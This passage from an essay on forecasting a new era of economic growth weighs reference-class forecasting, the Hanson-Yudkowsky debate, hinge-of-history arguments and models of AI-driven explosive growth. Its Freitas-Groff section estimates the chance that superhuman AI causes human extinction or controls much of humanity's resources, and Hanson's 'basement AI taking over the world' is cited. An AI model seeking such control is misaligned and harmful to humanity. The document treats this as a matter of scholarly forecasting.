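Every estimate based on doublings of output compares the present with the periods before farming and industry. A forecaster could instead compare the present with the years before electric power, the arrival of humans among other animals, or the many times someone announced a new age that never came. These comparisons give very different forecasts, so a forecaster needs a way to choose among them.

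### Forecasting from similar cases

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped write a school curriculum in Israel. He asked each member of the team to estimate how long the job would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked one member, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. His own estimate a few minutes earlier had been as short as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

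An estimate built from the particulars of a plan is an inside view, and one taken from the record of similar cases is an outside view. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), Bent Flyvbjerg, a specialist in large projects, traces the formal method, reference-class forecasting, to a 1979 paper by Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds out how they turned out, and moves the intuitive estimate towards the class average:

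corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r measures how well intuitive estimates have predicted past results, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose similar curricula took 8.5 years on average, the team's guess is 2 years, and r is 0.2. The corrected estimate is 8.5 − 0.2 × (8.5 − 2), or 7.2 years. The forecaster also widens the range of likely outcomes to match the spread within the class.

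The method works largely because people otherwise ignore what they already know. Buehler and colleagues (1994) found that people know their predictions tend to be too optimistic but still make optimistic forecasts for the next task. In one study, students expected to finish their theses in about 34 days and took about 55.

Flyvbjerg reports in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) that the American Planning Association endorsed reference class forecasting in 2005 for one-off local projects such as stadiums and museums. Even if a city builds only one stadium, planners can compare it with the many built elsewhere. In *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), Flyvbjerg insists on credible data from enough projects to support statistical conclusions, a standard that the transitions to farming and industry fall far short of.

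### The dispute of 2008 to 2010

Robin Hanson applied the idea to long-run growth in *Outside View of Singularity*, a blog post of 20 June 2008. By a "singularity" he meant a jump to a faster growth mode. He complained that most people writing about a future one imagined in detail how it might happen and forgot how quickly errors build up in such reasoning. He looked instead at four earlier cases (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and concluded that another was perhaps overdue.

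Hanson also used past transitions to predict who would gain from the next one. The pioneers of each new growth mode seemed to have won a smaller advantage over everyone else than the pioneers of the previous mode. He suggested that this was partly because the economy now doubles in fewer generations. People had also become better at copying innovations, so innovators no longer had to displace everyone else for their ideas to spread. And neighbouring economies had come to depend on one another, so Britain's industrial revolution enriched much of Western Europe. He therefore expected only moderate inequality next time, and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

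Hanson ended the post by warning that people usually defend an inside view by explaining why their case is an exception, as they did during the dotcom boom. He told readers to expect the same excuses about the next singularity.

The warning annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He answered with *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue in which Plato argues that since waking follows sleep, life must follow death. When his opponent, Phaecrinon, objects that death is different from sleep, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view. Phaecrinon replies that Kahneman's cases were almost as alike as tosses of the same coin, while Plato is comparing processes with quite different mechanisms. One could equally compare a life to a candle, which burns out and doesn't relight. If two people both claim the outside view but choose different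 reference classes, they can't settle their disagreement, whereas people who argue about causes can at least make testable claims.

Phaecrinon's best example is engineering. Nobody had landed on the Moon before 1969, yet engineers worked out in advance which of many possible designs would get there. He admits they could do this only because they understood the parts precisely. Without such understanding, he would draw even a tentative conclusion from causes only if the evidence were extremely lopsided. Yudkowsky also has Plato make a good point at the end, that people who argue about causes may agree more easily but still agree on something foolish.

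Hanson replied that he had meant only that people neglect the outside view, not that it should win every time. He saw no sharp boundary beyond which comparisons become useless. He said that comparing two things requires only a useful abstraction that covers both, and that social scientists have many that Yudkowsky didn't appreciate.

That November Yudkowsky proposed his alternative, the weak inside view, in which a forecaster reasons from causes but claims only rough, qualitative conclusions. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers had produced that trend, so he argued that progress should speed up if minds running a million times faster took over their work, though he wouldn't say by how much. One reader objected that computers already did a growing share of chip design, yet the doubling time hadn't fallen, because each generation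 of chips was harder to design than the last. A millionfold speed-up might well overwhelm that effect, but Yudkowsky had left it out, and omitting a relevant factor is a common mistake in causal reasoning.

Yudkowsky also asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of growth modes didn't continue. Hanson put the chance of that between a quarter and a half, though his post had sounded far more confident.

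Hanson also argued from causes. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which reprints their exchanges, he considers whether a small team could take over the world by building tools that help it build better tools. Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying something like this. He described the plan in 1962, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. Hanson argued that this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought that anyone hoping to change the world on that scale should do something as impressive as the evolution of brains, and that farming "sets too low a standard".

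In January 2010, a writer called "taw" proposed a third comparison on Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong. In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, taw argued that belief in a singularity belongs with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had a "consistent 0% success rate". Yudkowsky replied that taw's scepticism belonged with beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which had never been right either. He called this kind of exchange reference class tennis.

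Taw accepted that extraordinary things happen but doubted that anyone could reliably predict them, citing the fall of the Soviet Union. One reader objected that everyone he knew in intelligence in the late 1980s had expected the Soviet Union to last ten more years at most. When he asked a specialist for evidence, he heard of only two people who had made a firm prediction, one of them partly after the fact.

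Yudkowsky developed his objection in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He imagined a forecaster with records of well over a hundred homework assignments, nearly all finished a day or two before the deadline, although the students had expected to finish more than a week early. That forecaster can reasonably ignore the next student's reasons for expecting to finish early. Hanson, by contrast, had four very different growth modes and no record of how well anyone had predicted them. Yudkowsky proposed a rival reference class, consisting of the origin of life and the moment when human design began to outdo evolution. He pointed out that, whatever happened next, someone could say afterwards that it had resembled one class and not the others.

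Hanson objected that he had spent more time than most people engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to close the discussion. He argued that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's abstractions are.

Yudkowsky was right that experiments on predicting when homework will be finished can't justify much confidence in a forecast based on four growth modes. But he had no record of successful forecasts using the weak inside view either. The method that worked in experiments needs many similar cases, which neither he nor Hanson had.

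### Kokotajlo's proposal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, proposed in 2021 that people stop saying "outside view". He had heard them use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded strange. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. People were giving the other methods credibility because of experiments that had never tested them, so he asked people to name the method they were using.

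Ben Garfinkel, whose work on early growth data came up earlier, said he rarely found the term "outside view" unclear. He preferred a smaller change, from "the outside view" to "an outside view", because there is nearly always more than one.

Yudkowsky suggested that a forecaster is only drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another. Farming and industry differ so much that almost any large economic change would pass this test, but such a varied class is little help in predicting its next member. In Kokotajlo's terms, Hanson's forecast is partly trend extrapolation and partly analogy, which seems a fair description.

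### A survey of classes for AI

One answer to reference class tennis is to collect many classes and see how far they disagree. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), did this for superhuman AI. He estimated the chance that it would cause human extinction and the share of humanity's resources it would come to control. Neither is the same as a new growth mode, but his results show how much depends on the class. These are his weighted averages for fifty years:

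| Reference class | Chance of human extinction | Share of resources controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent or capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0.005% | |
| Governments and corporations | | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% (chance that a major invention transforms society) |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% (share of the economy) |
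| Defective products | 2.3% | |

Depending on how he combined the classes, the probability of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. The share of resources under AI control ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages from about 16% to 26%.

The results vary almost as much within a single class. About half of the species of very large land animals died out soon after humans reached them, so the rate is 50% if humans are the only intelligent species in the class. Freitas-Groff also divides this rate by the eight species of great ape, since the other seven haven't caused extinctions, and gets 6.25%. Dividing by 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. The result also depends on the type of average. The 6% share of resources in the first row is an arithmetic mean, and the geometric mean of the same estimates is 0.014%, about 400 times smaller.

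His figure for inventions comes closest to the chance of a new epoch. He uses a relative of Laplace's rule that starts with half a success and half a failure, so that after s successes in n trials the estimate is

(s + 0.5) / (n + 1)

Two transformative inventions would give an estimate of about 18% on a list of 13 and about 1% on a list of 199. His own estimates span nearly the same range, from 1.25% to 17.8%, and he admits that he chose subjectively which inventions to count.

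Freitas-Groff argues that the survey is still useful because it shows which class someone must rely on to reach a high or a low estimate. That is an advantage over reference class tennis, but he still uses personal judgement to weight the classes. He writes that superhuman AI most obviously belongs with earlier inventions, yet he gives that class far less weight than the arrival of a new species.

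### What four classes predict

Four comparisons account for most of the disagreement about another transition: epochal transitions, general-purpose technologies, evolutionary transitions and announced revolutions.

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use and keep improving, such as electricity or the computer. In 2005 the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 of them since the domestication of plants, more than half since 1750. Another is close to certain to appear within fifty years, but most have changed economic growth slowly and modestly. The first public power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still drove less than 5% of American factory machinery in 1899, and that productivity surged only in the 1920s, after manufacturers had redesigned their factories around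 them. Computers helped raise American productivity growth from about 1.5% a year to about 3% between 1995 and 2004, but it then fell back.

Commenting on taw's post, a reader called Larks concluded that flight, nuclear weapons and the end of the Cold War had all seemed momentous, yet the long-run growth rate had hardly changed. If AI followed the same pattern, it would change daily life over several decades while the world economy kept growing at about 3% a year.

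But the list of 24 also includes domesticated plants and the steam engine, which belong to the two epochal transitions. If two in every 24 such technologies start a new epoch, and about two and a half appear every fifty years, as they have since 1750, the chance of another epoch starting within fifty years is about 20%. This estimate is close to the one from doublings of output mainly because both rely on the same two events.

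*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* uses a shorter list of transitions, which ChatGPT supplied and which counts electricity, computing and telecommunications as one item. It examines what happened to the people who lived through each change. It concludes that farming made life worse for about 10,000 years and industry for about a century, so even a beneficial transition could begin with a bad period. The essay concedes that with so few cases, opinions about what is different now could easily outweigh the base rate. It also raises the possibility that the arrival of a smarter species would be a better comparison.

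The evolutionary comparison is about power more than growth. Humans came to decide the fate of chimpanzees, and other animals gained nothing from human inventions. Hanson agrees that some early transitions left their losers with almost nothing, but he expects AI to spread through copying and trade, as farming and industry did. Readers will find this more plausible if they think of AI as a technology that people will own than if they think of it as a new kind of competitor. The comparison can't be used to predict when another transition will happen, because it has only one clear case in the last million years.

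| Class | Known cases | Forecast for the next fifty years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochal transitions | Two or three | A possible jump to much faster growth | Few cases, very unlike one another |
| General-purpose technologies | About two dozen | At least one more, probably with growth near 3% | The class also contains the rare exceptions |
| Evolutionary transitions | One clear case | A possible change in who holds power | No usable rate |
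| Announced revolutions | Many | Growth much as before | It counts beliefs, not events |

### Revolutions that people announced

Taw's post named no particular failures, but it is easy to find people who said they were living through a third great transition, after farming and industry, or something close to it.

The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964) that farming and cities had carried humanity from "precivilised" to "civilised" society, and that science was now carrying it into a "postcivilised" one. He thought war, overpopulation or exhausted resources could still stop this "great transition". He noted that, for many statistics, half of the total for all human history had accumulated within living memory, though steady exponential growth would have the same effect. Much of what he hoped for did happen. World life expectancy has risen from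 about 50 to 73, and far fewer people work on farms. But these changes came mostly from industrial society spreading to more countries, and world growth has slowed since he wrote.

In March 1964 a committee of academics, journalists and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*, about revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machinery. The committee claimed that cybernation had begun an era as different from the industrial era as that had been from the agricultural one. It predicted that machines would soon produce almost without limit and need ever fewer workers, and it urged the government to guarantee everyone an income. But American unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, and the number of Americans with jobs rose from about 69 million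 when the committee wrote to over 160 million in 2025. The memorandum's claims about human rights held up much better, as Congress passed the Civil Rights Act within four months.

Alvin Toffler's *The Third Wave* (1980) counted farming as the first wave and industry as the second. He dated the start of the third to around 1955 in the United States, when office and service workers first outnumbered manual workers, and expected it to run its course within a few decades. Toffler predicted media for small audiences, customised goods and an "electronic cottage" where people would work from home. Small-audience media arrived with the internet. The share of American workers who worked from home rose only from about 2% in 1980 to about 6% in 2019, before a pandemic pushed it to 18% in 2021. The book was largely right about how people would live, but economic growth did not jump a third time.

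In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016), Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, divided the industrial era into steam, electricity and computers, and argued that AI, robotics, biotechnology and other fields were now combining to produce a change unlike anything humanity had experienced. His book includes a survey of more than 800 executives and experts about what would happen by 2025. Of these, 78% expected driverless cars to make up a tenth of all cars on American roads, and 82% expected shops to sell a mobile phone that doctors could implant. Driverless cars are still far below 1% of cars on American roads, and nobody sells such a phone. The 79% who expected nine in ten people to have regular internet access were closer, since about three in four now do. Ten years is a short test, and AI is still advancing quickly, so Schwab may have been early.

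None of the four changes has raised the growth rate of the world economy. They are famous cases, not a random sample. But a longer list would probably look worse, since people remember the more impressive forecasts.

Taw's 0% still doesn't follow. It counts only beliefs in a new world, and neither real transition depended on anyone believing in it. We can use a record of failed announcements to judge how much to trust the next one, but not to estimate how often transitions occur.

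### The transition that economists missed

The economists who lived through the start of the Industrial Revolution mostly expected growth to end. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that once a country had acquired all the riches its soil, climate and situation allowed, its wages and profits would be low. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always press against the supply of food. David Ricardo made the most careful argument in 1817. He reasoned that as population grows, farmers must use worse land, which makes food more expensive. Employers then have to pay higher wages just to keep workers alive, and profits fall until nobody has a reason to invest.

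Britain already had railways and thousands of steam engines in 1848, when John Stuart Mill described rich countries as "on the very verge of the stationary state", though he didn't expect the large countries of Europe to reach it soon. He also doubted that the machines invented so far had lightened anyone's daily work. British income per person has since risen about eightfold.

These were able people with good reasons for their view. Income per person had grown slowly all their lives, and Ricardo's argument describes a Malthusian economy well. He knew that better machines and farming methods could delay the end of growth, but he didn't expect them to keep improving for two centuries, or richer parents to choose to have fewer children.

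The historian Thomas Macaulay made a much better forecast in 1830. He suggested that by 1930 Britain would have fifty million people, better fed, clothed and housed than the English of his day, with machines in every house that worked on principles not yet discovered. The population in 1930 was about 46 million. Macaulay reached his forecast without a theory of growth, by looking at several centuries of improvement and asking why it should stop.

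This seems to favour Hanson, since extrapolating a trend worked better than the best causal reasoning of the time. But a different outside view would have been as wrong as Ricardo was. Song China and the Dutch Republic both grew for long periods before their growth faded, and a forecaster who grouped Britain with them would have expected its growth to fade too.

So a forecaster should discount both confident announcements and expert doubts, and it's possible to work out roughly by how much. Take the 15% chance from doublings of output as a starting point. Suppose that prominent writers are certain to announce a transition if one is coming, and have a 90% chance of announcing one in any fifty years even if it isn't. Hearing such an announcement then raises the probability only to

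0.15 / (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.9) = 16%

Suppose most economists would dismiss the idea 90% of the time when no transition is coming, and 70% of the time when one is, as most did in Ricardo's day. Their dismissal would then lower the probability of a transition only from 15% to 12%.

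## Is it too unlikely that the next transition falls in our lifetime?

Many people would find a 15% chance of another transition within fifty years absurdly high. Humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years and may last far longer, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if one of the few great changes in all that time came during our lifetimes. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer names this idea after Copernicus, who argued that the Earth is not the centre of the universe. DeBoer says we could be living at a special time, but that saying we are is "an extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence".

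DeBoer supposes that modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years and will last another 50,000. A 100-year life then covers 1/3,000 of that 300,000-year span. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes this calculation and rejects it in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*.

One in 3,000 is correct for a single event that is equally likely to happen in any year. But calendar years are a poor measure of exposure. About a sixth of all people ever born were born since 1750, a period that makes up about 0.1% of deBoer's 300,000 years.

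### MacAskill's argument

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a much more careful argument in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). The title comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that we live during "the hinge of history". Parfit thought that humanity could now destroy itself, but would be much safer if it survived the next few centuries. Others expect a superhuman AI to permanently settle whose values will govern the future.

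MacAskill asks whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or invest it. At a 5% return after inflation, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending now makes sense only if the present offers unusually good opportunities. He therefore defines the influence of a time as the good that someone could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time, instead of investing it. Because influence depends on what people know, a time can be pivotal without being influential. This would be true of a time when a hunter-gatherer could have changed the whole human future but had no way of knowing it.

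He tests the claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, say the top million out of an astronomical number. His main argument against it has three premises.

1. Before looking at the evidence, we should reason as if we were random members of the whole human population, past and future. Philosophers call this the self-sampling assumption. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a Scot who knows nothing else relevant should put the chance of being among its 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million.
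2. The whole population may be enormous. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, which at a billion people per century means 10,000 trillion people. If people also settled a thousandth of the stars in our galaxy, there would be about 10^24. The chance of being in the top million would then be 1 in 10^18. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, it would be 1 in 100 million.
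3. The evidence is too weak to overcome such a low prior, meaning the probability we start with. To raise 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, the evidence would have to be about ten million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor. A medical trial that only just reaches statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. The case for a hinge consists of informal arguments about technologies that mostly don't exist yet.

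MacAskill also calls the claim "fishy". If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, if we conclude that we are among the most influential people ever, we should suspect our reasoning. Suppose everyone at the hinge recognises it, and 1% of everyone else wrongly believes they are at the hinge too. With a prior of 1 in 100 million, someone who believes they are at the hinge has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

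He gives the example of Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unify China in 221 BC, so Li Si was right that a great deal was at stake, and was wrong only if he thought nothing as important would ever happen again.

MacAskill's other argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that later generations will probably be able to do more good with our money than we can, because knowledge and moral understanding should keep improving. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that women and people of other religions mattered less. We would rather such a person had left money to us than spent it trying to improve the distant future.

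### Being the most influential time and containing a transition

Someone can accept all of this and still expect a transition soon, because any number of periods can contain a transition even though only one can be the most influential. If AI changes the world as much as industry did, and ten more changes of that size follow, this century will have contained a transition without being the most influential.

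Influence also depends on what people can foresee and change. The first farmers had very little influence by MacAskill's definition, since they couldn't have known what farming would lead to, but they began one of the two best-known transitions. People who prevented a nuclear war might have enormous influence while the world economy kept growing at 3% a year.

The low prior applies only to the claim that we are the most influential people ever. For that to be true, we have to outrank everyone who will ever live, so every extra trillion people makes it less likely. But the number of people alive in a million years doesn't affect whether growth jumps in the next fifty. In the online debate over an early draft of MacAskill's paper, one participant compared the first year in which anyone was called Steve with the year that has the most Steves. A jump to a faster growth mode is more like a first,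 and we can expect firsts to cluster early in history without expecting the same of maximums.

### Ord's prior

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to MacAskill's prior even for the hinge claim. Human extinction and a permanent victory for one set of values can each happen only once. If such an event has the same chance in every century until it happens, it is more likely to happen in any earlier century than in any later one. The prior should therefore decline over time instead of being spread evenly over a vast future.

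To illustrate this, Ord used the same variant of Laplace's rule that Freitas-Groff applied to inventions. After n periods without the event, the chance that it happens in the next period is

1 / (2n + 2)

He assumed *Homo sapiens* was 2,000 centuries old, which gives a chance of about 1 in 4,000 for the next century. But he thought it better to count lives than years. He estimated that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, so the next century counts as about a twentieth of human history so far. That makes n about 20 and the chance about 2.5%, or about 5% under Laplace's original rule. With the birth figures used earlier, n is 18 and the two rules give 2.6% and 5% for the next fifty years.

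This changes the argument completely. Raising 2.5% to 10% takes a Bayes factor of only about four, which informal arguments might well supply.

MacAskill replied that Ord's answer depends heavily on when we start counting, and that early humans using the rule would have concluded that they were very likely to be the most influential people ever. The probabilities also don't add up to 1. If only three people will ever live, Laplace's rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the most influential, which total only 3/4 even though one of them must be. Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for a superlative such as "most influential" when the total population is known. He also thought MacAskill's prior was too strong, because it makes extinction in the next century almost impossible before anyone has examined the dangers.

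Ord seems right about events that can happen only once, and MacAskill about ordinary superlatives such as the funniest person in Scotland. The hinge claim has elements of both, because a century in which humanity's fate is settled is influential only if people can do something about it. Forecasting a transition involves no superlative, so Ord's approach suits it better, though it has the same problem with starting dates as every other estimate from past transitions.

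### Mogensen's reply

Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, argues that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that a vast number of people will follow us. If we knew his version was true, we would also know that humanity was in no danger of early extinction. But Parfit thought the present was critical precisely because our survival is uncertain.

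One could instead say that the expected number of future people is astronomical, which allows for early extinction. But then the low prior no longer follows. If N is the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions, the chance of being in the top million of them is the average of 1/N over all the possible futures, not 1 divided by the average N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, and a 90% chance that 10^24 people follow. The average N is so large that dividing 1 by it gives about 1 in 10^18. The average of 1/N is at least

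0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 1 in 77,000

which is about thirteen orders of magnitude larger.

This probability is still small, but mainly because a million people are a small part of any generation. The same reasoning gives at least a 10% chance that this generation as a whole will be more influential than any later one, since the last generation has no successors to outrank it.

Mogensen also finds a tension between MacAskill's two arguments. The argument from growing knowledge assumes that we are more influential than anyone before us. But about 100 billion people have already lived, so by MacAskill's own principle the prior chance of being among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000.

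He adds that MacAskill compares the wrong things, because someone deciding whether to spend or invest needs to know which does more good today. The value of spending may have risen since 1600, but the value of investing may have risen just as fast, in which case the historical trend gives no reason to wait. This is a good objection to MacAskill's advice about money, but it doesn't affect forecasts of growth.

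### Why present growth can't last

Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, argues that we already know our time is exceptional, from arithmetic alone. He assumes that the economy grows at 2% a year, roughly the rate in the richest countries, and doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would have doubled about 234 times:

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

To compare this with the matter available, he takes a high estimate of the mass of our galaxy, 4.5 trillion times that of the Sun. The Sun's mass is about 2 × 10^30 kilograms, and a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, weighs about 1.67 × 10^-27 kilograms. The number of atoms is then at most

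(4.5 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^30) / (1.67 × 10^-27) ≈ 5.4 × 10^69

Nobody could leave the galaxy within 8,200 years without travelling faster than light, so each atom in it would have to support about six economies the size of today's.

The conclusion hardly depends on the exact limit or growth rate. If the limit were a million times higher, growth at 2% would reach it only about 700 years later. At 3%, the world's current rate, the economy would reach the same size in about 5,500 years instead of 8,200. Energy use would reach its limits even sooner. Karnofsky cites an estimate that if energy use grew at 2.3% a year, people would need the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

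Karnofsky wrote *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* in response to some readers' objection that people could keep making life better without using more material. Output does measure value rather than weight, but if the population stayed the same, the average person's income would be 3 × 10^70 times today's, and it is hard to imagine what could be worth that much. Karnofsky claims that such an economy would require a far more radical change in how people live than any so far, not that it is impossible.

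So growth at the present rate must end, probably within a few thousand years. Unless the economy repeatedly collapses and recovers, this century will be among the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time. If humanity lasts for a billion years, or ten million centuries, that puts our century in the top 0.001%. We therefore can't dismiss a forecast merely because it implies that we live at a very unusual time.

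The arithmetic doesn't show how or when growth will end. Karnofsky lists three possibilities: stagnation, an explosion of growth that soon reaches physical limits, and collapse. He thinks stagnation is not the most likely, because growth has accelerated over history as a whole. But it hasn't accelerated since about 1960, and a slow decline to zero over several thousand years would be just as consistent with the calculation. If growth were equally likely to end at any point in the next 8,200 years, the chance of it ending in the next fifty years would be about 0.6%, and that includes endings without another transition.

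MacAskill uses a similar calculation, which he credits to Robin Hanson, and regards rapid growth as the best argument that our time is unusually influential. But he points out that the next few thousand years may be just as unusual, so rapid growth gives us little reason to single out this century.

### Who has the burden of proof?

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky asks how strong the evidence for a transition needs to be. He thinks people who call a forecast "too wild" usually have a simple comparison in mind. For example, the founder of a start-up may have good reasons to expect it to become the next Google, but almost no start-ups do. For his own claim, that this may be the most important century, the obvious comparison is with all other centuries. If our future is as long as our past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 of them, depending on when humanity began.

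If people or their successors do eventually establish a lasting civilisation across the galaxy, he thinks it reasonable to give a 10% chance that this happens within the next 10,000 years. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 1,000 per century. He puts the chance that this is the most important century at 15 to 30%, and admits that other evidence would have to justify the roughly hundredfold difference.

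His forecast for transformative AI itself needs much less evidence. He gives it about a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. Davidson's method, which uses little beyond how long and how hard people have tried to build artificial general intelligence, gives a 20% chance of it by then. The table shows the Bayes factor each claim would need.

| Claim | Starting probability | Probability to justify | Bayes factor needed |
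|---|---|---|---|
| We are among the million most influential people ever | 1 in 100 million | 10% | about 10 million |
| This is the most important century | 1 in 1,000 | 15 to 30% | about 180 to 430 |
| Transformative AI arrives by 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 |
| A transition begins within fifty years | 15% | 50% | about 6 |

All the starting probabilities are debatable, but they differ so much that someone could reasonably reject the claim in the top row and still take the one in the bottom row seriously.

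Karnofsky also distrusts any rule that would lead people living in the most important century to conclude that they weren't, but this isn't a good reason to abandon a low prior. A doctor who assumes that patients with headaches don't have brain tumours will be wrong about the few who do and right about nearly everyone else. If missing a tumour is disastrous, the doctor should order more scans, but shouldn't tell each patient that a tumour is likely. Similarly, high stakes can justify preparing for an unlikely transition without making it more likely.

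MacAskill's point about the next few thousand years is a stronger answer. Later generations may also live on one planet, early in human history and during rapid growth, so these features don't make a transition more likely in our fifty years than in the fifty after them. Karnofsky's best reason for singling out the coming decades is that AI research began only in the 1950s and has expanded quickly, so the next few decades could contain a large share of all the AI research ever done. That matters only if success in AI would cause a transition.

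## What could bring another transition within fifty years?

A rate estimated from past transitions gives no reason to expect one in the next fifty years rather than the fifty after. Most writers who expect a transition soon therefore name a cause, usually AI. Roodman thinks AI would be the most plausible reason if output rose far above the usual forecasts, though he doesn't take his model's explosion date of 2047 literally.

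A proposed cause of another transition also has to account for why growth would speed up now, after about sixty years in which it hasn't. In Kremer's model, a larger population produces more ideas, and those ideas allow the population to grow further. That loop broke when richer parents chose to have fewer children. AI matters to the argument because it might do the work that a larger population would have done.

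### Workers that output can buy

Tom Davidson argued in his 2021 report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy that an economy can get more machines by saving more of its output, but can't quickly get more workers, who take about twenty years to raise. As machines accumulate, each new one adds less because there are too few people to use it, just as a café with one barista gains little from a fourth coffee machine.

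AI could remove this limit in four steps:

1. AI systems and robots become able to do most human work, at lower cost than people.
2. Companies can then add workers by building computers and robots, which takes months instead of decades.
3. The extra output pays for more of these workers, who produce more output.
4. Some of them do research, which improves the technology that all the others use.

More ideas would again lead to more output, more workers and more ideas. Davidson argues that because this loop accelerated growth before about 1880, we should expect it to do so again.

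Davidson's second argument doesn't rely on the early growth figures, which are poor. Economists built many growth models to explain the steady growth of the last century. These models typically predict explosive growth, above 30% a year, when they also assume that machines can replace workers very effectively. At that rate, output doubles in less than three years. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain".

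### Partial and full automation

A small model shows how much depends on the share of work that machines can do. Let output be

Y = A × M^β × L^(1−β)

where A is technology, M is the stock of machines, L is the number of people and β is the machines' share of the work. Suppose people reinvest a constant fraction of output in machines, and research uses the same mix of machines and people as everything else. If research effort that grows by 1% a year makes technology grow by r% a year, long-run growth is

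g = (1 + r)(1 − β)n / (1 − (1 + r)β)

where n is population growth. The American research data that Roodman used, with a φ of about −2.1, imply that r is about 1/3. If population grows at 1% a year, the results are:

| Machines' share of the work | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|
| 35% (roughly capital's share of income today) | 1.6% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 60% | 2.7% |
| 70% | 6.0% |
| 74% | 26% |
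| 75% or more | No steady rate; growth keeps rising |

The first figure is below the actual 3%, partly because the number of researchers has grown faster than the population and poorer countries have been catching up. The pattern matters more than the exact numbers. Raising the machines' share from 35% to 60% adds about one percentage point to growth, but raising it from 70% to 75% has a far larger effect. The modest effect of automation so far is therefore weak evidence about what nearly complete automation would do.

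These are long-run rates, which an economy might take decades to reach. Full automation removes the limit on growth, but the take-off could still be slow because the machines' output must cover the cost of making more machines. Once automation is complete, machines can multiply without more people. Technology rises with the cube root of the number of machines, and so does the machines' growth rate. This is the hyperbolic equation from earlier, with B = 1/3. If the stock of machines were growing at 10% a year when automation became complete, its growth would pass 30% a year after 20 years. Starting from 3%, it would take 90 years.

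### A century of progress in a decade

Software could improve much faster than factories can multiply, since copying a program costs almost nothing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) makes the fullest case for rapid change on this basis. It estimates that each year human research effort grows by about 4%, while the research effort that AI could supply grows at least 25-fold, with a factor of about 10 coming from running AI more efficiently and a factor of 2.5 from additional computers. The difference matters little while AI does a small part of the work, but once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, total research effort will grow at nearly the AI rate.

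Getting a century of progress in a decade takes far more than ten times the effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort must rise about 600-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer scale up training and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, yet research effort by AI still rises ten-millionfold. Even if slow experiments raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, that increase would exceed it by a factor of a thousand. They expect AI to match human researchers within two decades, and a century of progress to follow in the next decade.

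They also expect an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that make more robots. They think it would start gradually, because people would have to help build the first robots, and they compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person.

Growth of 2% a year multiplies income per person about sevenfold in a century. Doing the same in a decade would take growth of about 22% a year. But a discovery raises income only after someone builds and installs what it makes possible, so a century of discoveries in ten years would probably bring much less than a century of economic growth.

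### Tasks that stay slow

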